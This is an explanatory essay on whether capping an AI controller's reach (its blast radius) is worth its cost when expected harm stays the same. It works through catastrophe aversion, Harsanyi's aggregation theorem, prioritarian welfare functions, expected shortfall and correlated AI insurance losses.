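# Capping how many users, agents or systems one AI controls when expected harm stays the same

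## What a cap on reach changes, and what it leaves the same

A cap on reach limits how many users, agents or systems one AI may control. That AI, the controller, may be a model that answers questions, an agent that acts on people's accounts, or a program that directs other agents. A failure in any of these affects everything it controls. The controller's blast radius is the number of users, agents or systems that one failure harms. Developers can cap their own systems, companies that deploy someone else's model can cap its share of their customers, and a regulator could require either.

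A cap makes the largest likely failure smaller. It also makes failures more frequent, because other controllers have to serve the users above the limit, and each of those controllers can fail too. If dividing the users changes nothing else, the harm averaged over many years stays the same, and the question is whether replacing a rare large failure with more frequent small ones is worth giving something up for. This question predates AI. In the 1970s, nuclear engineers noticed that the public seemed to accept daily hazards while worrying about possible disasters, and they inferred that people dislike disasters as such, as the economists Rheinberger and Treich recount in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016).

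ChatGPT shows the scale at which the question of a cap now arises. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the chatbot's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. On 8 October 2026, the company began moving everyone on its free plan and its Go subscription to one model, GPT-6 Luna, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026). *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item published by DoNews in December, cites Bloomberg figures of a little over 100 million paying users, which leaves roughly a billion people a week on a single model. News Wire noted that OpenAI's own safety report on the release recorded worse results than before on some tests concerning teenagers. Whatever caused those results went out to every free user in the same rollout.

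A chatbot has only loose control over its users, who can ignore its answers, but an agent takes actions itself. At its September conference, OpenAI introduced agents that take on "ongoing responsibilities", and its work and coding tools had passed 35 million weekly users by then, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, explain why the use of agents matters for the size of failures. They compare agents with a bank's credit model, which produces an estimate. Time, human review and a chance to reverse the decision usually separate a bad estimate from a loss, whereas an agent's actions take effect directly.

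### One controller or ten

As an invented example, suppose one controller serves 1,000,000 users and has a 1% chance each year of a failure that harms all of them. A cap of 100,000 users per controller then forces the operator to run ten controllers instead. Each has the same 1% yearly chance of a failure that harms everyone it serves, and they fail independently.

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. For the single controller, it is 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 users a year. For the ten controllers, it is 10 × 0.01 × 100,000, which is also 10,000. An individual user faces a 1% chance of harm under both arrangements.

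The cap makes failures more frequent. The chance that all ten controllers get through a year without failing is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one failure rises from 1% to 9.6%. An operator who could expect a year with a failure once a century can now expect one about every ten and a half years. Nearly all of those years are small failures in which only one controller fails, which has a 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or 9.14%, chance of happening in a given year. Two or more controllers fail in 0.43% of years, or about one year in 234.

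| Users harmed in a year | Probability with one controller | Probability with ten controllers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90.44% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 9.14% |
| 200,000 | 0 | 0.415% |
| 300,000 | 0 | 0.011% |
| 400,000 to 900,000 | 0 | 0.0002% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ |

The worst outcome, shown in the bottom row, is still possible under the cap. If all ten controllers fail in the same year, a million users are harmed, as before. The cap lowers the probability of that outcome from 1% to 0.01¹⁰, assuming the controllers fail independently. A single fault common to all ten would make the probability far higher, so the second figure should not be taken literally.

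Expected shortfall puts a number on the bad end of such a table. It is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, here the worst 1% of years. For the single controller the worst 1% of years are simply the years in which it fails, so expected shortfall is 1,000,000 users. For the ten controllers the calculation takes a few steps:

- Years with two or more failures make up 0.427% of all years and belong in the worst 1%. Years with exactly one failure fill the remaining 0.573%.
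- The average number of failures per year is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1. Years with exactly one failure contribute 0.09135 of that, so years with two or more contribute the other 0.00865.
- The worst 1% of years therefore contribute 0.00865 + 0.00573 = 0.01438 failures to the yearly average. Dividing by 0.01 gives 1.438 failures in a typical year of that group.
- At 100,000 users per failure, expected shortfall is about 144,000 users.

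So the cap cuts expected shortfall over the worst 1% of years by 86% without changing expected harm. The cut is smaller when more years are included. Over the worst 5% of years, expected shortfall is 200,000 users with one controller and about 109,000 with ten. Over the worst 10%, it is 100,000 in both cases, because those years contain every failure that either arrangement produces. Anyone who reports that a cap reduces "tail risk" by some percentage should also report the share of years used to calculate it.

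Value at risk, the loss at a chosen percentile of the distribution, is a cruder measure and would be misleading here. At the 95th percentile, it is zero for the single controller, which has no failure in 99% of years, and 100,000 users for the ten. The single controller looks safer only because its disaster lies beyond the percentile the analyst picked. Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall in their work on AI agents partly because value at risk can penalise an arrangement for being diversified.

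### Spread with the average held fixed

The two columns of the table differ by what economists call a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes outcomes more dispersed while the average stays the same. Moving a million users from ten controllers to one spreads outcomes in this way. The cap reverses that move, so it is a mean-preserving contraction.

Rheinberger and Treich build their account of catastrophe on this idea. They compare probability distributions over the number of deaths. One distribution is more catastrophic than another if, for every concave function f, the expected value of f(number of deaths) is no higher under the first. A concave function's graph bends downwards, as with f(k) = −k², which falls faster with each additional death. Straight lines also count as concave, so the condition must hold for both f(k) = k and f(k) = −k, which is possible only when the two distributions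 have the same expected number of deaths.

In the running example, −k² correctly ranks ten controllers above one, because the average of the squared number of users harmed is 1.09 billion with ten and 10 billion with one. Every other concave function f also ranks ten controllers at least as high as one. The harm under ten controllers is the average of ten quantities, each equal to 1,000,000 if a particular controller fails and zero if it does not. A concave function of an average is at least the average of the function's values, so the expected value of f under ten controllers is at least the average of ten identical terms, each equal to the expected value of f under one controller. This holds whether or not the controllers fail independently. Dividing users among controllers that each fail 1% of the time therefore never makes the distribution more catastrophic, though it would make no difference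 if all ten always failed together.

Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out distribution when expected harm is equal. Catastrophe acceptance is the reverse preference, and catastrophe neutrality is indifference. Rheinberger and Treich give the example of keeping the American President and Vice President on separate aircraft. Suppose each flight has a probability p of crashing. If the two travel together, both die with probability p. If they travel apart, both die with probability p², and exactly one dies with probability 2p(1 − p). The expected number of deaths is 2p either way, so a planner who separates them is catastrophe averse.

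The opposite choice can be just as reasonable. The same paper discusses a case from the economist Thomas Schelling in which a family of four must fly and one of the four available aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If each takes a different aircraft, exactly one of them dies. If they fly together, there is a one in four chance that they all die, and otherwise they all survive. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade the family to fly together, because that nearly eliminates the chance that any of them will be left grieving for the others. This preference is called catastrophe acceptance, and it doesn't imply carelessness about death.

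The modern definition generalises one that the decision analyst Ralph Keeney gave in 1980, which the philosopher Stefánsson sets out in *Catastrophic Risk*. Under Keeney's definition, a probability p of k deaths is more catastrophic than a probability p′ of k′ deaths if the expected tolls pk and p′k′ are equal and k is larger than k′. A one in a million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death. Stefánsson gives a transport example in which exactly one person dies on the roads every day, and each day there is an independent 1 in 155 chance of a train crash that kills 155. Roads and trains are each expected to kill one person a day, but the trains carry the more catastrophic risk. Keeney's version covers only gambles between some fixed loss and no loss. Ten controllers can produce eleven different outcomes, so the comparison here needs Rheinberger and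 Treich's broader definition.

This reasoning also applies to harms other than death. Stefánsson points out that the "fatalities" in such definitions can stand for the loss of any good, and may have to, because some losses unsettle a society far more than others. The number of users harmed by an AI system can therefore replace fatalities in the formula, but that count doesn't show whether each user suffers as much in a small failure as in a large one.

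Variance is an imperfect shortcut for this comparison. A mean-preserving spread always increases the variance, and the standard deviation of the yearly harm is about 99,500 users with one controller and 31,500 with ten. But Rheinberger and Treich warn that two distributions can have the same mean and different variances without either being a spread of the other. Variance ranks every pair of options with equal means, whereas their definition leaves some pairs unranked. This matters in messier comparisons, where a cap might remove the largest failures but create some medium-sized ones.

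Catastrophe aversion also differs from a wish to minimise the worst possible loss. A planner who looked only at the worst outcome would find a million harmed users in both columns and would have no reason to want the cap. The catastrophe-averse planner, as Rheinberger and Treich put it, cares about the likelihood of the worst outcome and also of the second worst, the third worst and so on. The case for a cap has to rest on that broader concern or on the falling probability of the worst outcome, because a cap doesn't make the worst outcome impossible unless the operator also cuts the total number of users.

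The spread of outcomes contracts most under the tightest cap, with a million controllers serving one user each. The expected harm is still 10,000 users a year, but the standard deviation is only about 100. A year without any failures would practically never happen. About 10,000 people would come to harm every year, give or take a few hundred, so the operator would face a steady toll instead of a gamble. Because both extremes have the same expected harm, a person's choice between them is a fair test of whether, and how strongly, that person is catastrophe averse.

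These definitions need precise probabilities, and Stefánsson names artificial intelligence among the risks for which nobody has them. The 1% in the running example is assumed. An operator setting a real cap would have to judge, with little evidence, how likely a total failure is and whether dividing the users changes that likelihood.

### The pure cap and other safety measures

Most measures that limit damage from an AI system also lower expected harm. A cap alone does not, and splitting expected harm into its parts shows why. Nagaraj and Lee adapt a formula that banks use for credit losses, in which expected loss is the probability that a borrower defaults, times the fraction of the loan lost, times the amount outstanding. In their version, an AI agent's expected harm is roughly the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its blast radius, which they define as how many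 records, accounts, systems or dollars the action can reach.

Under the formula, a cap lowers each agent's expected harm but not the total. Cutting one agent's blast radius from 1,000,000 users to 100,000 cuts its expected harm from 10,000 users to 1,000. But the other 900,000 users still need serving, and the nine additional agents that serve them each add an expected harm of 1,000, which brings the total back to 10,000. A regulator who assessed controllers one by one would wrongly conclude that the cap had reduced the expected harm to the public tenfold.

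A pure cap divides the same users among more controllers without changing each controller's probability of failing or the severity of a failure for each person. Nagaraj and Lee list blast-radius caps alongside human review, rollback, narrower permissions, rate limits and kill switches, and most of these change a part of the formula other than reach. Review stops some harmful actions before they happen. Rollback lowers severity by an amount that depends on the chances of detecting the harm in time and then repairing it. A kill switch helps only if detection is quick enough. In the running example, halving the single controller's chance of failing, say by removing a permission it did not need, would reduce expected harm to 5,000 users without changing the controller's reach.

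Testing on a few users first is the measure most easily confused with a cap, because it also limits reach, but only temporarily. Suppose that the yearly 1% risk comes entirely from one faulty update, that the operator gives each update to 10,000 users before anyone else, and that 90% of faults show up at that stage. Expected harm is then 0.01 × (0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000), or 1,090 users, compared with 10,000 without the trial. Expected harm falls because the operator learns from the first group and acts on those lessons before reaching the rest. The permanent cap in the running example involves no such learning. If one controller's failure led the operator to repair the other nine in time, expected harm would fall there too, but because of the repair rather than the cap.

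Reach is also harder to measure than a count of customers suggests. Nagaraj and Lee argue that the relevant blast radius is the one under stress, when an attacker activates dormant permissions and finds routes to wider access. If a controller is assigned 100,000 users but its credentials also open the other 900,000 accounts, it has no effective cap. The same attack tends to make harmful actions more likely and detection less likely, so the factors in the formula worsen together. In a simulation with illustrative numbers, they found that expected harm was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. A barrier that held against such an attack would stop the blast radius from growing just when a failure was most likely. It would reduce expected harm as well as its spread, so it would do more than a pure cap.

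In practice, limiting an AI's reach tends to bring other changes, some helpful and some not. Ten controllers might each get less testing than one would. If that raised each controller's yearly chance of failure from 1% to 1.2%, expected harm would rise from 10,000 to 12,000 users a year. The operator would be accepting that increase in exchange for a smaller chance of a very large failure. Unless the effect of the cap itself is separated from these other changes, advocates can credit it with the benefits of better testing, and critics can blame it for problems caused by dividing control badly.

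### Where the disagreement lies

Someone who counts only expected harm is neutral between one controller and ten and would give up nothing for the cap. Others would give up something for it, some because they think harming a million people at once is more than ten times as bad as harming 100,000, and some because they would give the worst outcomes extra weight even after counting every harm in full. Still others would prefer a single controller because they would rather have fewer bad years or because they think like Schelling's family. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts: whether damage grows faster than the number of people affected, whether separate controllers fail independently, whether dividing control leaves each controller as reliable as before, and what must be given up to divide it.

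## The case that only expected harm should count

One argument for counting only expected harm considers the cap from a single user's point of view. In the running example, she faces a 1% risk of harm each year with or without the cap. Suppose the nine extra controllers cost $2 million a year, which the operator recovers by charging each of the million users $2. The cap then leaves her $2 poorer and no safer. If each user cares only about what may happen to her, all million will reject the cap. A regulator who imposes it anyway makes everyone's prospects worse in order to change how many people are harmed at once.

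That conflicts with the ex ante Pareto principle ("ex ante" means before the outcome is known). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, define the principle this way. If one prospect is at least as good as another for every person, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. The principle's appeal is its individualism. On this view, policies are good or bad because of what they do for people, and society has no separate interest to weigh against theirs.

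Public bodies do reason this way. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine breast screening for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that, for each woman, the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) uses the case to argue against this reasoning, because screening would have considerably helped the women who were going to end up among the worst off because of undiagnosed cancer.

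### Harsanyi's theorem

The Pareto principle alone settles only choices in which people's prospects don't conflict. The economist John Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem shows that the principle settles far more when combined with the standard theory of choice under risk. He published the theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The numbers come from choices between gambles. Suppose a user's year without harm has a utility of 1 and a year in which a failure harms her has a utility of 0. If she would accept a week without service to avoid a 0.5% risk of harm, but not to avoid a smaller risk, a year with that week has a utility of 0.995.

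Four axioms support the theory. A person can rank any two options (completeness), and someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of a third option into both options doesn't change which one the person prefers (independence). And no outcome is so bad that a person should refuse every chance of it, however small (continuity). Stefánsson notes that continuity can be hard to accept when the bad outcome is human extinction, because it implies that a small enough risk of extinction is worth taking for a 0.1% rise in global GDP. But he also points out that people cross the road to pick up a $10 bill, at some risk to their lives.

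Expected utility theory doesn't make a planner neutral about caps. She could assign a utility of −k² to a failure that harms k users, maximise the expected value of that, and prefer ten controllers to one. Harsanyi's theorem rules this out. It has three assumptions, which Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out: each individual's preferences satisfy the axioms, the planner's preferences satisfy them too, and the planner respects the Pareto principle. It follows that the planner's utility W for any option p must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities,

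W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The weights need not be equal. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal treatment by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes that differ only in who has which level of well-being are equally good.

The running example shows why the sum rules out −k². Compare a 10% chance of harm to all million users with the certainty of harm to exactly 100,000 of them, chosen at random. Every user faces a 10% risk in both cases, so by ex ante Pareto the two are equally bad. Let D be how bad the planner considers harm to all million, with a year of no harm set at zero. The gamble's expected badness is 0.1 × D, so harm to 100,000 people must be one tenth as bad as harm to a million, assuming the planner doesn't mind which 100,000 they are. With −k² it would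 be one hundredth as bad. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof relies on a two-person version of this step, in which a gamble where both people win or both lose is as good as one where exactly one of them wins.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities represent people's choices under risk and need not measure how well off they are. If utility rises more and more slowly with well-being, as a square root does, then adding up utilities favours people who are badly off, which is no longer utilitarianism. Sen was right, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept. But his objection does not help the case for caps, because the planner still adds up one term per user, and each user's term is the same with one controller as with ten.

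Harsanyi's second argument was about an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. The observer would face a 1% risk with or without the cap, but would have to pay $2 if the cap were in place. The philosopher John Rawls objected to treating ignorance of who one is as a lottery with equal probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato report that later writers have generally abandoned that step.

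### What users would want with full information

The most important reply challenges ex ante Pareto itself. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger treats both with one of two medicines. The first leaves both with considerably impaired sight (a utility of 0.8 each). The second gives one child perfect sight (a utility of 1) and leaves the other child's sight severely impaired (0.65), with each child equally likely to get the better result.

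Each child's expected utility from the second medicine is 0.825, so ex ante Pareto favours it. But suppose Teresa gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off and, if she knew the outcome in advance, would choose 0.8 for both children over 1 for Adam and 0.65 for Bill. She would choose the same if the names were reversed. She therefore already knows what she would choose with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that it would be irrational to choose anything else. The children's guardians both favour the second medicine only because neither knows which child will lose.

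*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009 working paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010) makes the general case. Welfare economists normally put people's informed preferences ahead of their uninformed ones, and people form preferences over prospects without knowing the outcome, which is what matters. On this view, a million users each refusing to pay $2 doesn't settle whether the cap is worth having.

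Yet the reply gives little support to the cap. A planner who knew that the single controller would work all year would keep it and save everyone $2, but if she knew that it would fail, she would want ten. Her informed choice depends on facts she doesn't have, so she can't use the principle of following it to decide. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge that their argument doesn't apply when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, and one controller serving everybody is close to that case.

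The argument is stronger against harm that occurs at a steady rate. With one user per controller, the planner knows almost exactly how many people will be harmed this year, but not which ones. If she gives extra weight to the worst off, she may be right to buy better protection for everyone, even at a price that each user would refuse to pay given their own 1% risk.

Fleurbaey's own method goes further and favours the single controller. For each possible result, he asks what level of well-being, shared equally by everyone, would be just as good as the unequal distribution, and then takes the expected value of that level. One way to calculate the level is to average the square roots of people's utilities and square the result. If one of ten controllers fails, 90% of users have a utility of 1 and the rest have 0, which gives 0.9², or 0.81. Over all possible years, the expected value is about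 0.981 with ten controllers. With one controller, everyone has the same outcome, so there is no inequality and the expected value is 0.99. Fleurbaey would therefore choose the single controller even if a cap had no other drawbacks. He regards "catastrophe avoidance" as an illusion. He thinks it appeals to people because they imagine the catastrophe also endangering later generations, and that those generations should be counted from the start.

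Fleurbaey also found a result that he calls a serious challenge to his own position, and he offers only partial answers to it. The result concerns a planner who meets two conditions. When some people face a risk together and everyone else faces none, she respects the first group's unanimous preference about it. She also never ranks one option above another when she knows she would rank it lower whatever happened. A planner who meets both conditions must rank options by a weighted sum of expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, which implies neutrality.

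It may also matter who chooses the cap. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that someone appointed to serve people's expected interests has good reason to base decisions on their prospects. But they argue that public officials are also responsible for how well-being ends up distributed. By that reasoning, the $2 argument should carry more weight with a company acting for its customers than with a regulator.

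### Concern for the worse off and the two-person coin toss

Dropping ex ante Pareto doesn't by itself produce a preference for caps. Rheinberger and Treich show this with a case adapted from the economist Peter Diamond, in which a fair coin is tossed and two people's lives are at stake. In arrangement A, both live if the coin lands heads and both die if it lands tails. In B, the coin decides which one of them dies. In C, only the second person dies, however the coin lands. The expected number of deaths is one in every arrangement, but A is the most catastrophic.

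A social welfare function turns each arrangement into a single number for comparison. Here uᵢⱼ is the utility of person i when the coin lands on side j, which is 1 if they live and 0 if they die, and pⱼ is the probability of that side, which is ½. Two of the functions below are prioritarian, meaning they give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. They do this with a strictly concave function φ, such as the square root.

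- **Utilitarian:** Σᵢ Σⱼ pⱼuᵢⱼ. Add up everyone's expected utility.
- **Ex ante prioritarian:** Σᵢ φ(Σⱼ pⱼuᵢⱼ). Work out each person's expected utility, apply φ to it, and add up the results. This favours people with poor prospects.
- **Ex post prioritarian:** Σⱼ pⱼ Σᵢ φ(uᵢⱼ). Apply φ to what each person actually ends up with, add up, and average over the two sides of the coin. This favours people who end up badly off.

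| Welfare function | A: both die or neither | B: exactly one dies, by coin toss | C: the second person dies for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 2φ(½) | 2φ(½) | φ(1) + φ(0) |
| Ex post prioritarian | φ(1) + φ(0) | φ(1) + φ(0) | φ(1) + φ(0) |

All three functions rank A and B equally, but the ex ante prioritarian function ranks C lower. With square roots, A and B score about 1.41 and C scores 1. This difference reflects Diamond's objection to Harsanyi that giving both people a chance is better than condemning one of them in advance. The objection doesn't support a cap, because each user faces the same 1% risk whether there is one controller or ten.

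For a million users, the utilitarian total is 990,000, the ex ante prioritarian total is 1,000,000 × φ(0.99), and the ex post prioritarian total is 990,000 × φ(1) + 10,000 × φ(0). Each total is the same for one controller as for ten, because all three functions add up a separate term for each person. The totals therefore depend on each user's own risk, not on whether users are harmed together.

Economists have devised welfare functions that do respond to people being harmed together, but these functions can't be separable in that way. The value of protecting one group would then depend on how well off other people are, even those the protection doesn't affect. Many scholars regard that as a defect, according to Rheinberger and Treich. A regulator using such a function couldn't decide how much to spend on protecting one controller's users without knowing how well off the other 900,000 were.

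### Cost-benefit analysis and other uses of the money

Governments that use cost-benefit analysis for safety rules take the neutral view in practice. The standard method multiplies the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay $80 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk, together they would pay $8 million to prevent one expected death. The US Environmental Protection Agency was using roughly that figure when Rheinberger and Treich wrote.

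Removing the risk in the coin-toss case is therefore worth $8 million in A, B and C. The method adds no premium for A because it starts from what people would pay to lower their own risk, and that risk is the same in A and B. Rheinberger and Treich point out that the best-known economic models of climate change add no premium for catastrophe either, because they also rest on a utilitarian welfare function.

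An analyst can deliberately add a premium for catastrophe. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner did this when he estimated the benefit of preventing human extinction in 2100. He chose a high value of $28 million per life to reflect the horror of extinction, and for 12 billion people the total was $336 quadrillion. People may also be willing to pay extra to avoid rare disasters, and cost-benefit analysis can count what they would pay. But before charging AI users for a cap on this basis, someone has to show that they have this preference and how strong it is.

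The same arithmetic yields an argument from opportunity cost. Suppose each harmed user loses $2,000, so that expected harm in the running example is $20 million a year. The cap costs $2 million and doesn't change expected harm. If spending that $2 million on testing instead would cut the single controller's yearly chance of failure from 1% to 0.8%, expected harm would fall by 2,000 users, or $4 million, a year. An operator who chose the cap would be accepting harm to an average of 2,000 more people a year to avoid a rare year in which a million are harmed.

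Rheinberger and Treich's model of safety spending gives the general rule. They suppose that N people each pay c(e) for a level of safety effort e, that more effort reduces the loss l(e) to each person affected, and that E[d] people can expect to be affected. A utilitarian planner raises the effort until

N × c′(e) = −E[d] × l′(e),

which is the point at which the next dollar spent on safety prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Only the expected number of people affected appears in the condition. A pure cap doesn't change that number, so if the effort costs the same and works equally well with or without the cap, the planner should choose the same level of it.

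The opportunity-cost argument depends on how the money saved by avoiding a cap would be used. A company that saves $2 million may spend it on advertising instead of testing, and testing becomes less productive as the easy faults are fixed. Neither point would persuade a risk-neutral planner to pay for the cap, since she would rather return the money to users. But both matter to people who would pay something for a smaller worst case, because they mean those people would have to give up less to get it.

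### What the neutral view must assume

The neutral view requires harm to be proportional to the number of people affected. The argument from the single user works only if she loses the same amount from a failure whether it hits 100,000 people or a million. If a larger failure would leave her waiting longer for repairs or compensation, the cap improves her prospects, and she might pay $2 for it. Ex ante Pareto would then count in favour of the cap. Whether harm is convex, meaning that it grows faster than the number of people affected, is a question of fact, and someone who counts only expected harm can accept either answer.

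Mongin and Pivato explain that Harsanyi's theorem also requires people to share the same probabilities. Suppose two people agree on at least one comparison, and they and the planner all follow the statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which lets each person have their own probabilities. If the planner also respects the Pareto principle, two people with different tastes must hold identical beliefs, so no such planner is possible for people who differ in both.

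This matters in practice because people disagree about AI systems. Two users may both oppose a cap, one because she thinks the single controller will never fail, and the other because he thinks failures are common and would bring down all ten controllers together. Their reasons contradict each other, so their agreement is poor evidence that the cap is a bad idea.

Even if the 1% figure is wrong, expected harm is the same for one controller as for ten, as long as all of them share the same chance of failure. If that chance were anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, expected harm would be between 1,000 and 50,000 users a year under either arrangement. A cautious planner might use a rule that Stefánsson describes for such cases and judge each option by its lowest expected utility across the range. The options would still tie for a planner who adds up harm to individuals.

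The uncertainty becomes a problem when a planner has to compare the alternatives. The case for testing instead of the cap depended on reducing the annual failure rate from 1% to 0.8%, or from one failure a century to one every 125 years. No operator has a track record long enough to confirm such a change.

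## The case that large failures do disproportionate damage

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagined three environmental problems that a government could eliminate at a given cost. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people. The second has a 50% chance of killing 400. The third is certain to kill 200. Each causes 200 expected deaths, so a planner who counts only expected deaths has no reason to tackle one before another. Sunstein would start with the first. Rheinberger and Treich report his argument that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the American population, would harm society much more than a million times as much as losing 200.

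Sunstein keeps expected utility theory but rejects the number of people affected as the measure of harm. Stefánsson points out that expected utility theory gives an outcome no extra weight for being a catastrophe, so its badness has to be included in its utility. Anyone who defends a cap on these grounds has to say what additional damage a large failure does, and to whom.

Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with this argument, because it rules out extra weight for a large failure only when each harmed user loses the same amount as in a small one. If users lose more in the larger failure, or if it also hurts people who never used the system, harm grows faster than the number of users affected, and a utilitarian should want the cap.

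*The Social Mismanagement of Risk* (Linnerooth-Buyer, 1993) describes the moral objection that planners who worry about large death tolls seem to value lives more when people die together. The argument from convex harm also avoids this objection, because a planner can count every death equally and then add the survivors' losses. In Sunstein's first problem, the survivors would have to keep a country running with a third of its people.

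The separate flights of the US President and Vice President show how the calculation works. Let p again be the probability that a flight crashes, H₁ the harm from losing one leader and H₂ the harm from losing both. Expected harm is then

- together: pH₂
- apart: 2p(1 − p)H₁ + p²H₂

Flying together is worse whenever H₂ is more than twice H₁, however safe the aircraft are. That is plausible for the President and Vice President, because the Vice President's job includes replacing the President. But for Schelling's family, harm may grow more slowly than the number of deaths, because if they all die together, nobody in the family is left to grieve.

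Leaving aside years in which two controllers fail, the cap reduces expected damage if a failure that affects a million users does more than ten times the damage of one that affects 100,000.

### Why damage might outgrow the number affected

A large failure can leave no working substitute. Stefánsson imagines a remote village whose only two doctors would be very hard to replace. Under one option, exactly one of them dies. Under the other, both die or neither does, with a 50% chance of each. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but only the second option can leave the village without a doctor.

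When an AI provider fails, its customers also need substitutes. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), over 80% of deployments depend on just three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath other AI products. Suppose every provider can take on 15% more work. If a provider with a tenth of the market fails, its rivals can absorb all its customers. If one with a third of the market fails, they can absorb only 30% of its customers, leaving 23% of the whole market without service.

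Large failures can also exceed a repair team's capacity, so users wait longer. Suppose a faulty agent corrupts people's accounts and the operator can restore 10,000 a day. A failure that hits 100,000 users takes ten days to fix, and the average user waits five. A failure that hits a million takes 100 days, and the average wait is 50, so ten times as many people wait ten times as long on average. In the running example, the cap would cut expected waiting time from 500,000 user-days a year to about 50,000, with the same repair team.

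This applies only to damage that staff have to repair case by case. An operator can correct a chatbot's wrong answers with one update, which may take no longer for a million users than for 100,000. In the outage of July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty software update within hours, but computers that had already crashed couldn't download a correction, and technicians had to fix many by hand. The insurer Chubb warns its corporate customers that AI incidents unfold faster than people can respond and that errors replicate across transactions, both of which would lengthen the queue for repairs.

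Irreversible losses make large failures disproportionately harmful when recovery depends on what survives. A species may recover from losing 90% of its members but cannot recover from losing all of them. A company can rebuild one office's customer records from copies held elsewhere, unless the same agent has overwritten the copies too. Irreversibility alone doesn't have this effect, because a deleted record is just as lost in a small failure as in a large one.

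Finally, a large loss can destabilise institutions and hurt people not counted among its victims. Stefánsson suggests that this destabilisation is often what makes a loss catastrophic. Posner (2008) notes that the New Orleans flood caused enormous losses even though it killed only about 1/250 as many people as the Indian Ocean tsunami. According to Reinsurance News, the Swiss Re Institute, the research arm of a large reinsurer, warns that AI outages could interrupt business along supply chains. A manufacturer can probably cope when one of its ten suppliers stops work for a week. If all ten stop because they rely on the same failed AI system, the manufacturer may have to close, even if it uses no AI itself.

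### One fault and thousands of insurance claims

The most detailed evidence concerns insurers, whose business depends on policyholders not all claiming at once. In most years, few homeowners have a fire, and everyone else's premiums pay for the damage. But companies that run the same AI model may all need to claim in the same week if it fails.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from an agent that misfired at one company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*. But he told the Financial Times in November 2025 that they couldn't afford a mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 think-tank report, quotes this remark and compares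 the danger to the CrowdStrike outage.

Kalinich's comparison doesn't by itself show that harm is convex, because 1,000 losses may simply add up to more money than one. Harm starts to grow disproportionately when claims exceed the capital available to pay them. In the running example, at $2,000 per harmed user, the bill averages $2 billion over the worst 1% of years with one controller and about $288 million with ten.

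CSIS reports that OpenAI has secured up to $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks. If a million users were split equally among ten controllers, and a failure cost each affected user $2,000, cover of that size would pay in full for the $200 million lost when one controller failed. If a failure hit all million users, it would pay each of them only $300 of the $2,000 they had lost.

The operator might still pay the rest. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. But OpenAI's business customers might recover little after a failure of any size, because its standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. An unpaid claim also doesn't increase the total loss in dollars, though a $1,700 loss is harder for one user to bear than for an insurer's many shareholders.

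Total damage increases if insurers respond to a large failure by withdrawing cover that businesses need. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the September 11 attacks caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, and that insurers then restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the risk. Trout and colleagues write that the loss of this cover halted construction and grounded aircraft. They estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. That would make the total at least 20 times the direct damage.

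That estimate describes a scenario and isn't a forecast. As Rosanes notes, critics have pointed out that the company behind the report sells AI insurance and would gain from a larger market. Insurers also seem willing to withdraw cover without a catastrophe. By April 2026, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS. Insurers want these exclusions partly because they fear simultaneous claims, but also because they can't see how their customers use AI, and a cap on reach wouldn't give them that information.

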